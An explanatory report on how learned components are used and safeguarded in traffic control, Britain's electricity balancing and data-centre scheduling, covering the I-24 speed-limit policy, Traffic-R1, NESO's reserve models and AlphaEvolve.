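The fullest public account of a learned traffic controller on a working road describes one that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville. On 8 March 2024, the learned policy began controlling the electronic speed-limit signs along 17 miles of the highway. The signs hang on 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. They are meant to slow drivers gradually before a queue, so that fewer have to brake hard. A team led from Vanderbilt University built the system with the Tennessee Department of Transportation. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail.

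The policy replaced a hand-written rule called speed matching. When traffic measurements crossed set thresholds for long enough, that rule set the displayed limit to roughly the slowest speed measured nearby, rounded to a multiple of 10 mph. Signs further back showed limits that rose in steps of 10 mph.

All 67 signs use the same network with the same weights. For each sign, the policy receives five numbers:

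- the traffic speed at the sign's own radar sensor, which is usually a little further down the road;
- the *occupancy* there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor;
- the speed at the sensor of the next sign upstream, where traffic is coming from;
- the occupancy at that sensor;
- the limit already chosen for the next sign downstream.

The last number lets the software coordinate the signs. Every 30 seconds the software starts with the sign furthest down the road and works back towards the oncoming traffic, so it can take account of the sign ahead when it sets each one. An earlier version also used the number of vehicles passing, but the team dropped this because it added little and might have skewed the policy.

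The policy chooses among 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 mph. It does not receive the time of day, the weather or any measurement from further away. Since every sign has the same inputs and options, the team could train on a few signs and copy the trained policy to the rest.

### What training rewarded

The reward for each sign is a weighted sum of three terms. Zhang and colleagues gave the formulas in 2023:

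| Term | How the formula works | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | −10 if traffic moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30; otherwise 0 | 0.2 |
| Safety | a positive reward for an orderly step, such as 50 before a sign showing 40; a penalty if the limit is more than 10 mph above the next sign's, at 2 points for every 10 mph of difference | 0.3 |
| Mobility | rises from 0 to 1 as the measured traffic speed goes from 0 to 70 mph | 0.5 |

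The safety term measures whether the speed limits on the signs step down gradually, which the designers expected to make driving safer. It does not measure crashes. The mobility term depends on how fast traffic moves, not on the limit displayed, so a high limit increases it only if traffic speeds up. The team searched for the weights that gave the best performance.

The team trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial simulator that models individual vehicles. The simulated road was a seven-mile westbound stretch of the interstate with a busy on-ramp. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to cause a jam at the ramp. In the second hour the flow fell by half and the jam cleared. Eight signs upstream of the ramp used the policy, and the others stayed at the maximum. The team set the share of drivers who obey the signs at only 5 per cent, a guess at local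 habits, although those drivers also slow the traffic behind them.

During training, the critic could use information from all eight signs, but the policy had only its five local numbers. One run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. All three terms improved at first and then fluctuated, which Zhang and colleagues attributed partly to the conflict between stepping speeds down and keeping traffic fast.

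To find out what rule the policy had learned, the team estimated how much each input contributed to its decisions. When a sign changed because a jam was forming or clearing, the policy relied mostly on current speed and occupancy. Between free-flowing and jammed traffic, it relied more on the limit chosen for the next sign. This is roughly what the designers had intended, but the team examined only five examples of each of six kinds of change, so they would probably have missed odd responses in rarer conditions.

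### The mask, and why the reward was not enough

The software applies a set of guards before a trained policy's choices reach the signs. The most important is a *mask*, which removes forbidden options before the policy selects one.

The US manual on road signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where signs warn of a slowdown. For each sign, the mask removes any limit more than 10 mph above the one chosen for the next sign downstream. If the downstream sign shows 40, the mask removes 60 and 70, leaving 30, 40 and 50. The policy then can't select 60, even if it gave 60 the highest probability. The rule applies only to slowing down, so if the downstream sign shows 70, all five limits remain available, including 30.

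The safety term already penalises steep drops, but accepting the penalty sometimes gives a higher return. Showing 60 before a sign that shows 40 lowers the reward by 4 points, or 1.2 after weighting. If doing so once also raised the weighted mobility reward by 0.02 a minute for the rest of a two-hour simulation, those gains would add up to about 1.4 with γ at 0.99, the value used on I-24. This is more than the 1.2 lost, so the controller would get a higher return by breaking the rule.

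A larger penalty would make this less likely, but it could push the policy towards poor behaviour that never breaks the rule, such as showing 30 everywhere. The policy could also still break the rule, because training makes a penalised action less likely but not impossible, and a network can respond unexpectedly to observations unlike its training data.

In simulated three-hour tests with 34 signs, the policy without a mask broke the rule an average of 0.9 times per run in one scenario, never in another and twice in a third. With the mask, there were no violations in any of the three. The real signs needed about 34 million decisions in the first six months, so even one violation per million would have meant 34 illegal drops.

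The safety term was still useful because the team used the mask only for testing and on the road. During training, the policy had to learn from the reward to lower speeds gradually, so the mask only has to stop the remaining mistakes.

### Guards that change the choice afterwards

The other three guards correct a limit after the policy has selected it.

The first, also called speed matching, keeps the displayed limit close to the speed of traffic. If the policy selects 30, the software replaces it with the traffic speed rounded up to a multiple of 10, as long as this is no more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign. For example, if traffic is moving at 43 mph and the next sign shows 60, a choice of 30 becomes 50. If the policy selects 70 in dense traffic moving at 38 mph, the sign shows 40. The software leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged.

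The traffic management centre asked for this guard so that staff could easily explain the limits to drivers. Zhang and colleagues accept that it rules out more unusual strategies for breaking up waves of stop-and-go traffic, even though such strategies are one of the attractions of reinforcement learning.

As the next guard, the software displays the policy's choice or the local maximum, whichever is lower. The policy uses a top limit of 70 for every sign, but some stretches have a permanent maximum of 65 or 55, and operators can set a lower one during roadworks.

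The last guard removes a *bounce*, a single sign with a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. If drivers would pass signs showing 30, 60 and 50, the guard lowers the middle sign to 50, the higher of its two neighbours. It does not change longer bounces, such as 30, 60, 50, 40.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues published a slightly different formula for this guard, which uses the lower neighbour and would give 30, 30, 50. Both versions remove the bounce, but the 2024 formula would keep drivers at 30 for another half mile. A reader can find this difference by comparing the two short formulas, but could not find it by comparing two sets of network weights.

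Hand-written guards can also interfere with each other. The software applies local maximums after the mask, so a maximum could lower one sign from 70 to 55 while the sign before it still shows 70. The published steps do not include a second check of the 10 mph rule, but the traffic centre's own software, SmartWay CS, checks the limits against its constraints before displaying them.

Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98 per cent of the policy's decisions reached the signs without a guard changing them. This figure needs some care:

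- It leaves out signs with a lower local maximum. With those included, the share was 81.3 per cent westbound and 87.4 per cent eastbound.
- It is an average over whole days, and when the road is clear the right answer is usually just 70. In the eastbound peak, even without the signs that have a lower maximum, the share was 86.5 per cent.
- It counts the mask as part of the policy, so it does not show how often the mask removed the option that the network preferred.

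The guards therefore did more of the work when traffic was heavy, which is when the signs matter most.

### From the simulator to the road

The team released the controller in stages. After training the policy with eight signs, the team tested it in a simulation of the full 17-mile westbound road, with 34 signs, more than one bottleneck and different shares of drivers obeying the limits. The team then added the guards.

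The controller then went through an *open-loop test*, in which it ran on live data from the real sensors but its choices did not appear on the signs. In a revised version of *MARVEL*, Zhang and colleagues describe the morning of 8 January 2024, when a crash at about 9.10 caused a kind of jam that was not in the training simulation. The controller responded sensibly by lowering the speed limits behind the jam. When its behaviour in these tests was unsatisfactory, the team changed the algorithm.

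Open-loop tests can reveal a strange choice or a software fault without putting drivers at risk. But because drivers aren't reacting to the signs, the tests cannot show whether the signs improve traffic or whether problems build up over time, such as the controller lowering the limit again after drivers slow down for the first one.

New versions normally spend about a month in this kind of testing at Vanderbilt. Staff then run an acceptance test, connecting the new version to the traffic centre's current software and going through a checklist of its responses. The new version controls the live signs only after this test, while a copy runs at Vanderbilt so that engineers can monitor it and deal with faults. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases of the system containing the learned policy through this process.

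Training still differed from conditions on the road in some ways. For example, sensors in the simulator updated every minute, while the real ones update every 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also found that simulated observations differed from real ones more than real observations differed from day to day.

### Traffic-R1, a language model that picks the lights

The I-24 policy takes in five numbers and outputs a speed limit. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger network to control traffic signals, a language model with 3 billion weights already trained on general text. The model receives a written description of a junction, including the number of vehicles queuing and approaching in each lane. It writes out some reasoning, then chooses one of four green phases, which let traffic on either the north–south or the east–west road go straight or turn left. In the simulator,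 each green lasts 15 seconds, followed by 5 seconds of yellow and red.

Training had two stages. For the first, the team collected 3,000 traffic situations with an expert-approved answer to each. A language model proposed a signal phase, a simulator tested it, and two from a group of eleven traffic-control experts reviewed it and corrected it if necessary. The data contained only the final choices, so the model would develop its own reasoning instead of copying someone else's.

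The model then answered each question several times. An answer earned one reward for matching the experts' choice exactly and another for following the required format. Suppose one of four answers matches. Leaving format aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average, 0.25, takes the place of the critic. The matching answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes the matching answer more likely.

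A policy that only copies experts is unlikely to become much better than they are, so the second stage used a simulated grid of 16 junctions, with a reward based on queue lengths and waiting times. The method divided the total reward for a run equally among its steps. A poor decision therefore received as much credit as a good decision in the same run, and the model could only learn to tell them apart by averaging over many runs. The team also let neighbouring junctions exchange written messages, such as a warning of approaching heavy traffic.

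Neither training stage checked whether the model's written reasoning was sound, although Zou and colleagues present it as a way for people to understand the controller's decisions. The first stage rewarded only the final choice and the format, and the second only the effect on traffic. *ProcessLight* (2026) argues that training language models to control signals can reinforce mistakes in their reasoning when the final choice happens to be right. One of Zou and colleagues' examples suggests that this concern is justified. The model recommends the north–south phase so that a group of students can cross the road, and describes it as a pedestrian crossing phase, but in its list of options that phase is a green light for vehicles going straight ahead.

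An unnamed Chinese city uses Traffic-R1 at ten junctions, normally to draft signal plans rather than to control the lights directly. A separate learned model forecasts the next day's traffic from 30 days of records. Traffic-R1 drafts a plan from the forecast, and human experts review and approve it before it takes effect. Traffic-R1 makes immediate changes only during incidents, under supervision. Zou and colleagues say that safety rules and regulation made fully automatic control infeasible.

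Everyday operation is therefore closer to an old-fashioned timed plan than one would expect from the training. The model learned to pick the next green light from live queues, but it usually writes the next day's timetable from a forecast. Its success at picking lights is only indirect evidence that it writes good timetables. However, a person can read the whole timetable before it affects any driver, which is impossible when a controller chooses a new light every 20 seconds.

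*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) uses a language model in a different way. It argues that real-time signal control is too time-sensitive and safety-critical to leave to a language model directly, so another controller proposes the signal changes. The language model explains them to staff and suggests adjustments, and a safety filter checks each action.

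### Which part of the San Anselmo controller is learned?

San Anselmo, a small town north of San Francisco, switched on what officials call an AI-based signal controller at its busiest junction in August 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026), the controller tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians in three dimensions. It uses their positions and speeds to simulate the traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best timing for either throughput or safety from a set of permitted signal plans.

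This description does not identify which part is learned. It is based on a television news report, *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (Ramos, 2025), and was not meant as a technical specification.

The part most likely to be learned is the one that recognises road users in the camera images, because engineers now nearly always use neural networks for that. The town's assistant public works director also emphasised the sensing. In Governing's *Can Artificial Intelligence Fix Small-Town Traffic?*, he contrasted the technology with typical detection cameras, saying it can determine the speed and position of vehicles up the road.

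The simulator might use written equations for how vehicles accelerate and brake, or a learned model of how drivers behave. Selecting a plan doesn't require learning, because a program can simulate each permitted plan, add up the waiting time and choose the plan with the lowest total. Such a program would resemble the hand-written controller in Chattanooga, which also used a traffic model to compare possible timings, but it would be faster. A developer could instead train a policy to select the plan, which would also fit the public description.

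What an inspector would need to test depends on which parts of the controller are learned. Restricting the controller to permitted plans prevents it from giving green to two conflicting streams of traffic, whichever part is learned, but does not protect against sensing errors. If the cameras miss a cyclist who is still crossing, the simulation contains no cyclist, and the controller may end the green too early under a permitted plan. If only the sensing is learned, the inspector should concentrate on cases such as bicycles at night, pedestrians in heavy rain and vehicles hidden behind a bus. If the selection is learned as well, the inspector also needs to test how the controller responds to unusual traffic when the cameras have detected everyone correctly.

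## What is learned in balancing electricity and computing load

Great Britain's electricity system is easier to examine than San Anselmo's traffic signals, because its operator publishes project reports, plans and slides about its software. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), known until October 2024 as National Grid ESO, matches supply and demand from a national control room. It divides this work between learned models, formulas that engineers wrote, and people, rather than leaving it to a single "grid load balancer" program.

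### What frequency shows

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to match the power customers are using at every moment. The voltage alternates 50 times a second, and the large generators in power stations turn in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, they speed up. *Volta programme*, Ahmadi's set of slides on NESO's plans, lists holding the frequency at 50 Hz among the control room's tasks.

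The speed of the fall depends on how much energy the rotating machines hold:

fall in frequency per second = 50 × shortage ÷ (2 × stored energy)

Suppose the machines hold 150,000 megawatt-seconds and supply is 300 MW short. The frequency then falls by 50 × 300 ÷ 300,000 = 0.05 Hz every second, so unless something else changes, it is 0.2 Hz low after four seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy parts that rotate in step with the grid, so as they replace older power stations, the same shortage usually makes the frequency fall faster.

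Markets do most of the matching in advance. Generators and buyers sign contracts with each other and have a financial incentive to keep to them. NESO's *Innovation Annual Summary 2024/25* (2025) describes the operator as a "residual balancer", which pays companies to raise or lower their output or consumption when the contracts leave a gap. That leaves four jobs:

| Job | When | Method in Great Britain | What people decide |
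|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | a year to minutes ahead | older models and, increasingly, learned ones | how to interpret and adjust the forecast |
| Setting reserve | days to hours ahead | a fixed calculation, which a learned model is replacing | how much risk of a shortfall to accept |
| Dispatch (telling units what to produce) | mostly minutes ahead | optimisation and rules that engineers wrote | which instructions to send |
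| Fast response | within seconds | a formula in each device | how much response to buy |

Fast response is the closest of the four to the popular picture of an automatic balancer, and it normally involves no learning. A generator or battery measures the frequency where it is and changes its output in proportion to the error. For example, a 100 MW battery might follow the rule

extra output = 100 MW × fall in frequency ÷ 0.5 Hz

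so that a fall of 0.1 Hz brings 20 MW. Nobody in the control room could react quickly enough to do this by hand. The formula is also simple enough for engineers to calculate beforehand what thousands of such devices will do together.

### Where the forecasts are learned

Solar power is the clearest case of a learned forecast. NESO can't directly measure the output of most rooftop panels, so when a cloud passes over a city, the control room sees the drop in output as a rise in demand for power from the grid. In the Solar Nowcasting project, NESO and the non-profit Open Climate Fix trained neural networks on satellite images and weather predictions to forecast solar output from a few hours to a day ahead. NESO's innovation summary reports that this cut the mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast errors, by 20 per cent.

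The summary also estimates that a better forecast might save £35 million a year. NESO expects the error to fall by about 50 MW and values each megawatt-hour at £80, so over the 8,760 hours in a year the saving is 50 × 8,760 × £80, or about £35 million. This assumes that the error falls by an average of 50 MW across all hours, including the night, and that every megawatt-hour of error costs the full wholesale price. The estimate was made before anyone could have measured the effect on bills.

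NESO's *Energy Forecasting Strategy* (2025), a draft for consultation, says the solar forecasts from this project are "available operationally" on NESO's new forecasting platform. It also says that NESO uses third-party forecasts only for reference and that none feed the control room's systems. It does not say whether the Open Climate Fix forecasts count as third-party, so their availability on the platform is weak evidence that dispatch depends on them.

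NESO's own wind forecasts moved to the platform in November 2024 and its solar forecasts in May 2025. A NESO performance report says the new wind forecasts are significantly more accurate. According to the strategy, developers first built both forecasts to reproduce the older system's method, and planned to add richer weather data and the best available machine learning over the following year. Some of the early improvement could therefore have come from a better data supply or cleaner software rather than from machine learning.

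Demand forecasting is at an earlier stage. According to slides from NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (March 2026), a new day-ahead tool had reached beta release, but neither the forecasting team nor the control room had gone live with it. NESO was also preparing a Real Time Predictor for the control room, with a screen where engineers can review and adjust the learned forecast of the demand curve before any other software uses it.

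Forecasting demand is also getting harder because customers increasingly react to prices. If a forecast of high demand raises the price, some customers will use less, and the forecast will turn out too high. NESO identifies this feedback loop in its strategy as a problem future methods must deal with. Data from years when few customers saw changing prices contains few examples of it for a model to learn from.

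### Quantile loss, or what it costs to be wrong

Forecasts are never exact, so NESO holds *reserve*, which is generating or storage capacity kept ready to cover forecast errors. An ordinary forecast gives a typical value, but a reserve model has to estimate the amount that would be enough in, say, 95 cases out of 100, called the 95 per cent *quantile*.

Developers can train a model to estimate it by choosing a suitable objective, the *quantile loss*, also called pinball loss. Let *y* be the reserve that turns out to be needed, *q* the amount the model recommends, and τ the chosen level, here 0.95:

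- if the reserve falls short, loss = τ × (y − q)
- if there is too much, loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)

The penalty is 0.95 × 100 = 95 for a shortfall of 100 MW and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for an excess of 100 MW. A shortfall of 100 MW therefore carries the same penalty as an excess of 1,900 MW.

To see why this leads to the 95 per cent quantile, suppose the current recommendation falls short with probability *p*, and add one more megawatt. In the cases that were short, the loss drops by 0.95. In the others it rises by 0.05. On average the loss changes by

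0.05 × (1 − p) − 0.95 × p = 0.05 − p

Adding a megawatt lowers the loss if the reserve falls short more than 5 per cent of the time, and removing a megawatt lowers it if the reserve falls short less often. Training therefore pushes the recommended reserve towards the amount that falls short 5 per cent of the time.

In a hypothetical set of 100 half-hours with similar weather, the grid needed 500 MW of reserve in 60 half-hours, 900 MW in 30, 1,300 MW in 8 and 2,000 MW in 2.

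| Reserve held | Half-hours that fall short | Average loss at the 95% level | Average loss at the 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW | 10 | 63.3 | 55.9 |
| 1,300 MW | 2 | **43.3** | 19.9 |
| 2,000 MW | 0 | 64.3 | **12.9** |

The best choice from the same records is 1,300 MW at the 95 per cent level and 2,000 MW at the 99 per cent level. The extra 700 MW comes from treating a megawatt of shortfall as 99 times as bad as a megawatt of excess, instead of 19 times. People have to choose that ratio by weighing risk and money, because it cannot be learned from training data.

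At a 95 per cent level, reserve falls short in about 2.4 of the day's 48 half-hours on average. A shortfall need not cause a blackout, since the operator can usually buy more power at short notice for a higher price. But the quantile controls only how often reserve falls short, not by how much. The loss for a shortfall of 2,000 MW is exactly twenty times the loss for one of 100 MW, although the larger shortfall could be far more than twenty times as dangerous.

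### Reserve setting at NESO

Until recently the operator calculated its reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed, from statistics of past errors. This was a hand-written formula with fitted parameters, in the terms used for traffic signals. It accounted for differences between summer and winter, but gave the same basic reserve levels for calm and stormy days within a season.

National Grid ESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* (2023) describes the replacement, which the operator developed with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. The models predict the combined error from the solar, wind and demand forecasts and from power stations that deliver more or less than they declared. The team removed sudden breakdowns from the power station errors. Engineers first chose inputs they knew mattered, such as wind speed. Later the team started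 with all available inputs and dropped those that duplicated others or contributed little.

One model forecasts five days ahead, one runs at 6 am for an auction of the next day's reserve, one makes another day-ahead forecast at 11 am, and one forecasts six hours ahead. Staff make the decision illustrated in the table above on a dashboard, where they choose a model and the percentage of shortfall they expect to accept. The project report does not name the training objective, but it describes a method for converting a quantity of reserve into a quantile and back.

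Control room staff insisted on an explanation for each recommendation, so the dashboard shows *SHAP values*, which divide the difference between a recommendation and the model's average among the inputs. If the average is 1,200 MW and today's recommendation is 1,400 MW, the values might attribute 300 MW to uncertain wind and −100 MW to the time of day. An engineer who knows that a large wind farm is out of service can then discount the wind part. The values show how the model reached a recommendation but not whether it is correct. The project's code for detecting drift, meaning changes over time in the inputs or in the errors that the models predict, is therefore at least as important.

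Estimates of the benefit have changed a little over time. National Grid ESO's *electricity margins* page gave an early figure of 300 MW less reserve, on average, in each half-hour. The 2023 project report gives 380 MW less upward reserve, which covers a shortage of power, and no change in downward reserve, which covers a surplus. NESO's 2025 strategy puts the potential reduction at 400 MW and the saving at £2.5 million a month. Smith Institute's *Using explainable AI to reduce risk and improve efficiency* suggests a saving of millions of pounds a week when energy prices are high, several times NESO's estimate.

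All these comparisons use the old static method as the baseline. A reserve level that changes every half-hour, even one set by a simple formula, has an obvious advantage over one that changes twice a year. An engineer could have written a rule to hold more reserve when strong or changeable wind is forecast. Without a comparison against such a rule, nobody can tell how much of the 400 MW comes from machine learning and how much from using the weather forecast at all.

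In 2023 the next step was an open-loop test, which the operator calls *shadow mode*, to collect feedback from staff. In November 2025 NESO described the tool as "being operationalised". The webinar slides of March 2026 list it under recent progress, apparently as live in the existing control-room systems, with a "strategic implementation" still to come. Another NESO project is meant to produce separate recommendations for different parts of the country, because spare capacity in Scotland may not help southern England much if the lines between them are full.

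### Dispatch still runs on written optimisation

Dispatch means telling particular power stations, batteries and wind farms to change their output. The software for this mostly uses *optimisation*, in which engineers write down a cost and a set of limits, and a program searches for the cheapest combination of changes within those limits. For example, if NESO needs 300 MW more and a full power line limits gas plant A to adding 150 MW, the program must find at least 150 MW elsewhere.

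| Unit | Available | Price per megawatt-hour | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 100 MW | £70 | 100 MW |
| Gas plant A | 300 MW | £90 | 150 MW |
| Gas plant B | 300 MW | £110 | 50 MW |

The cost is £26,000 an hour. Without the limit on the line it would be £25,000, because plant A could supply the remaining 200 MW. Real programs handle many more units and limits, but an engineer can still check whether an answer breaks a limit and compare its cost with that of an alternative.

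The figure of 300 MW comes from a forecast. If the true need is 400 MW, the optimiser will still return the cheapest way to supply 300 MW, and the missing 100 MW will have to come from reserve. Someone who inspected only the optimiser would find no fault in it. The term "grid load balancer" is most misleading here, because much of the learning is in the forecasts, and engineers wrote the optimiser that uses them.

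An optimiser's inputs can be wrong even when no machine learning produced them. In early tests of new battery data, covering 19 units over two days, NESO found that the owners' submissions overstated how much energy was available for dispatch. The submissions apparently included energy already committed to other services. NESO changed its method to protect that energy before using the new data in the optimiser.

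NESO's *Balancing programme* page describes the newer tools, including a bulk optimiser that can prepare instructions for many units at once and a separate rule-based method for wind farms. The larger National Dispatch Optimiser calculates advice for the whole country every five minutes. In March 2026 it was running alongside the older technology it is due to replace.

Control room engineers remain responsible for the instructions and sometimes don't follow their tools' advice. The industry calls it a "skip" when they choose a more expensive unit over a cheaper one. Some skips have good reasons, such as a network limit that the price list doesn't show. One NESO project aims to bring engineers' choices and their tools' advice closer together, and NESO's dispatch plans include an engineer on duty around the clock just for batteries.

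### What Volta would add

Volta is NESO's programme for putting more machine learning into the control room. Its largest project, the Grand Optimiser, is a partnership with Tapestry, part of X, the innovation laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the project's products as an overall design, an architecture plan, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. These do not include a working system, though the announcement could give the impression that a Google system is about to run the British grid.

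The intended system would still combine learned models with optimisers. The models would produce many possible paths for demand, wind and solar over the coming hours. A series of linked optimisers would then search for instructions that work across those paths, taking account of how each decision affects later options. For instance, a battery that discharges at 5 pm can't also cover the peak at 6. The plan would allow for a range of outcomes instead of relying on a single forecast, but it could account for an unlikely, dangerous outcome only if the learned models included it among the paths.

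Ahmadi's roadmap, dated to the third quarter of 2025, put both the trials alongside the control room and the complete system in later stages running to the end of 2027. In slides for a conference of energy regulators in April 2026, Woodhouse (2026) still presented the new dispatch system as a vision. NESO estimates that the Real Time Predictor will save £43 million a year. It calculated this in the same way as the solar figure, by multiplying a 50 MW reduction in error by the number of hours in a year and by £100 per megawatt-hour.

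### Reinforcement learning for switching the network

An operator can also relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output. Power divides among routes according to their electrical properties, so opening or closing switches in a substation changes how much flows along each line. If one line is at 110 per cent of its limit and a parallel line is at 60, changing the connections in a substation may shift enough power to the second line to bring the first within its limit. This can cost far less than paying a generator to stop.

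The difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. A substation where each of ten circuits can connect to either of two metal bars has 512 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10²⁷. A program can calculate the power flows for one arrangement fairly quickly, but it cannot try them all.

This makes reinforcement learning attractive. The policy observes the flows on the lines and the positions of the switches, and its actions change those positions. The reward might be the spare capacity left on the lines, with a large penalty for a blackout. In a cautious design, the policy only proposes a shortlist of actions. As a safeguard similar to the mask on I-24, a conventional power-flow program then calculates the result of each action and rejects any that would overload a line.

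As far as public accounts show, learned switching is mainly a research subject. France's grid operator, RTE, has supported the research with competitions on simulated networks. Advising human operators would be the natural next step, because they often have a few minutes to check a switching decision. Live control without that check would be a much larger step. NESO's published balancing roadmap, which runs to March 2028, includes no reinforcement-learning controller for switching.

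### When many devices follow one signal

Automation in people's homes can also strain the grid. If 100,000 car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, switch on when a cheap tariff starts at midnight, they add 700 MW to demand, almost twice the reserve that National Grid ESO's learned models were expected to save. With the stored energy in the earlier example, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.12 Hz a second. This can happen even if every charger does what its owner wanted and none uses machine learning.

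Britain guards against this by law. Under regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charge point must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its rate. The maximum delay must be remotely adjustable, up to 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel the delay. It does not apply if equivalent software has already added one, or if the charger is providing a response service to the grid, which requires it to act quickly.

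The delay turns the sudden 700 MW step into a rise of about 70 MW a minute, which other generators can follow. With the longer maximum, the rise would be about 23 MW a minute. The peak stays the same, because all the cars are charging by ten past midnight. Lowering the peak would mean spreading the start times over hours, for example by giving customers cheap periods at different times.

The Regulations also require chargers to come with default hours that avoid 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays, though owners can change them, according to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*. This moves charging away from the old evening peak, but it also makes many chargers likely to start at 10 pm, which is one of the times when the random delay is useful.

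Learned controllers could make load harder to predict. A company might train a charging policy in a simulator of one house, using past electricity prices. One car has no noticeable effect on the price, so the policy learns to wait for the cheapest half-hour. If the company copies it to 100,000 homes, all the cars charge in the same half-hour and it stops being cheap. The policy has caused its own distribution shift. Testing it in one more house would not reveal this, and a random delay of ten minutes would only make the rise in demand less sudden. The developer would have to simulate many homes together, or add a hand-written limit on how many cars can charge at once.

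### A scheduling rule that nobody wrote

Data centres also have to balance load, by deciding which machine should run each job. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, which makes those processors useless for most new jobs. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls these "stranded resources".

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 GB free, so the job would take all its free memory and leave 2 processors that other jobs couldn't use. Machine B has 8 processors and 32 GB free, so it would still have 6 processors and 24 GB for other jobs. A scheduler can use a formula to score every machine for each job and pick the best one, and a better formula wastes less capacity.

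Google used a system called AlphaEvolve to find such a formula for Borg, the software that allocates work in its data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (14 May 2025) explains the method. Language models propose short programs, and an automatic test runs and scores them. The system stores the results and bases the next round of proposals on the more promising programs. People supply the test, which serves as the objective.

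Google DeepMind reports that the resulting rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The announcement does not include the baseline or the method of measurement. The figure is plausible for a small improvement to a rule that Google applies to an enormous number of jobs, but no outsider has checked it.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the AlphaEvolve rule as a simple function that scores how suitable a machine is. Google DeepMind says engineers preferred readable code because they can interpret it, debug it and predict what it will do. A person can read the rule even though no person wrote it, whereas neural networks are usually neither written by a person nor readable. An engineer can work out which machine the rule would choose for a given job and change a line if the choice is bad, but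 still has to run the rule to learn how much capacity it saves across a whole data centre.

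## Tests in simulation and on benchmarks

Most published evidence for learned components comes from simulators and fixed sets of test recordings. A simulator can run the same rush hour under two controllers, so the weather or a football match cannot explain a difference in the results. It also records the position of every vehicle, which street sensors cannot do. Testers can change one condition while holding the rest constant, and nobody is hurt if a controller causes gridlock across the town.

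These tests can measure a gain very precisely, but the same gain may not appear on a street, depending on what the simulator leaves out. The size of the measured gain also depends on which controller the new one is compared with.

### Large gains and their baselines

The gains reported from a simulation of Sheppard Avenue in Toronto are typical of those that researchers claim. In *Multi-Hop Upstream Anticipatory Traffic Signal Control With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a signal controller that also takes account of congestion further upstream, giving less weight to more distant queues. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026), vehicles on a stretch with 12 junctions spent a total of about 2,303 hours under the city's signal plan and 1,878 hours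 under the learned controller, a drop of 18.5 per cent. Time spent in queues fell from 1,171 to 901 hours.

The team calibrated the simulated demand with public traffic counts, and the city's own plan is the right baseline for deciding whether to replace it. But the 19 per cent saving does not show how much a hand-written adaptive rule would have saved on the same road.

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) compares a learned controller with two baselines at a simulated junction in Kuwait. The learned controller cut average delay by 46 per cent compared with fixed timing and by 34 per cent compared with vehicle actuation, a decades-old method in which arriving vehicles extend the green. If fixed timing causes 100 seconds of delay, actuation causes about 82 and the learned controller 54. A town with fixed timing could therefore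 get about 18 seconds of the 46-second reduction by installing detectors and switching to actuation.

### When the traffic changes

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, used a harder baseline, actuated control optimised separately for each traffic pattern tested. Each learned policy kept the same weights across all the patterns. The simulated junction was hypothetical and had four approaches, and the drivers followed the software's default behaviour.

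The team trained one policy on a single traffic pattern and another on three patterns, including that one. On the shared pattern, both cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel. The team then tested both on a very different pattern that neither had been trained on. The policy trained on one pattern caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both going straight and turning left. The policy trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control in most directions.

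The exceptions were the northbound and southbound left turns, where drivers waited slightly longer than under actuated control. Only 60 vehicles an hour made each of these turns, and the reward depended on the total delay of all vehicles. Making 60 drivers wait ten seconds longer adds 600 vehicle-seconds of delay, which a policy can offset by saving one second for each of 600 drivers on the main road. The paper's conclusion that this policy consistently outperformed actuated control is therefore a little too strong.

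Kwesiga and colleagues also kept demand between half the junction's capacity and slightly above full capacity. In lighter traffic, minimum green times determine most of the timing. In much heavier traffic, nearly every green runs to its maximum, so all the controllers behave alike. The tested range is sensible for comparing controllers, but the average gain over a whole day, including the night, would probably be smaller.

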